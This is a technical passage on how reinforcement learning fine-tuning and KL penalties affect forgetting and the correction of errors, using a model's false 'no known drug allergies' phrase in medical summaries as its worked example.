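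Later studies agree that reinforcement learning often causes less forgetting than imitation, but they do not agree that KL fully explains why. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and performance losses on other tasks. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) studied a 3-billion-parameter model in which reinforcement learning preserved more earlier skill than imitation did, despite a larger KL. Reinforcement learning also kept about 68% of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that the original model had used for the task, compared with 52% after imitation. The study covered only one model, and reinforcement learning started from the imitation-trained version, so the two methods weren't independent.

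Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a stronger challenge in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Reinforcement learning caused substantial forgetting of the earlier tasks. GRPO's KL penalty didn't reduce the forgetting and made the new tasks harder to learn.

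Their explanation is that GRPO measures KL on prompts from the current task, while forgetting depends on how the model's behaviour changes on earlier ones. They prove that

$$|\text{change in average reward on the old task}|\;\le\;B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens, and $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average KL per token on the old task. The bound is loose for long answers. With rewards from 0 to 1 and 500 tokens, guaranteeing a change of at most 0.1 requires an average KL of 0.00004 per token. KL on the new task says little about this quantity unless the two tasks are similar.

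A KL penalty on current prompts is better suited to preventing overcorrection within the task, because it applies to the kind of answers that training is changing. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, a slightly stronger penalty kept answers informative.

### The risk of correcting too little

The same resistance is harmful when the feedback is right, because it delays the correction. Suppose the model writes "no known drug allergies" in 90% of summaries where the record has no information about allergies, and a reliable grader penalises it every time. If each batch lowers the phrase's probability to the edge of the clip range, the probability takes 13 batches to fall below 5% with $\varepsilon=0.2$, and 28 with $\varepsilon=0.1$.

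A KL penalty can permanently prevent a model from fully correcting an error. Suppose the false phrase lowers a summary's reward by 0.1, because it is one claim in ten, and the program doesn't rescale the reward. With a KL coefficient of 0.15, which Berger and colleagues used for chest X-rays, the best policy still writes the phrase 82% of the time. Training for longer wouldn't help, because writing the phrase less often would increase the penalty by more than the reward.

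Some evidence suggests that limiting updates can also limit improvement. In Rojas Nunez and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning preserved more of the original model but improved less on the new task. In "MedGuardBench", Qwen3-8B had an F1 score of 43.7 for detecting allergy and adverse-reaction risks after imitation training. GRPO raised it to 68.7, while the model's overall false-alarm rate barely changed, from 16.0% to 15.7%. Stopping after imitation to avoid overcorrection would have left many of these risks undetected.

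Developers may be able to avoid part of this trade-off by changing the training data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that low learning rates can reduce forgetting but require many more steps. Mixing in data from the model's original training allowed a high learning rate without much forgetting. For the allergy problem, developers could similarly include many patients with real allergies and reward the model for reporting them, so that large updates against invented allergies don't also teach it to leave out real ones.
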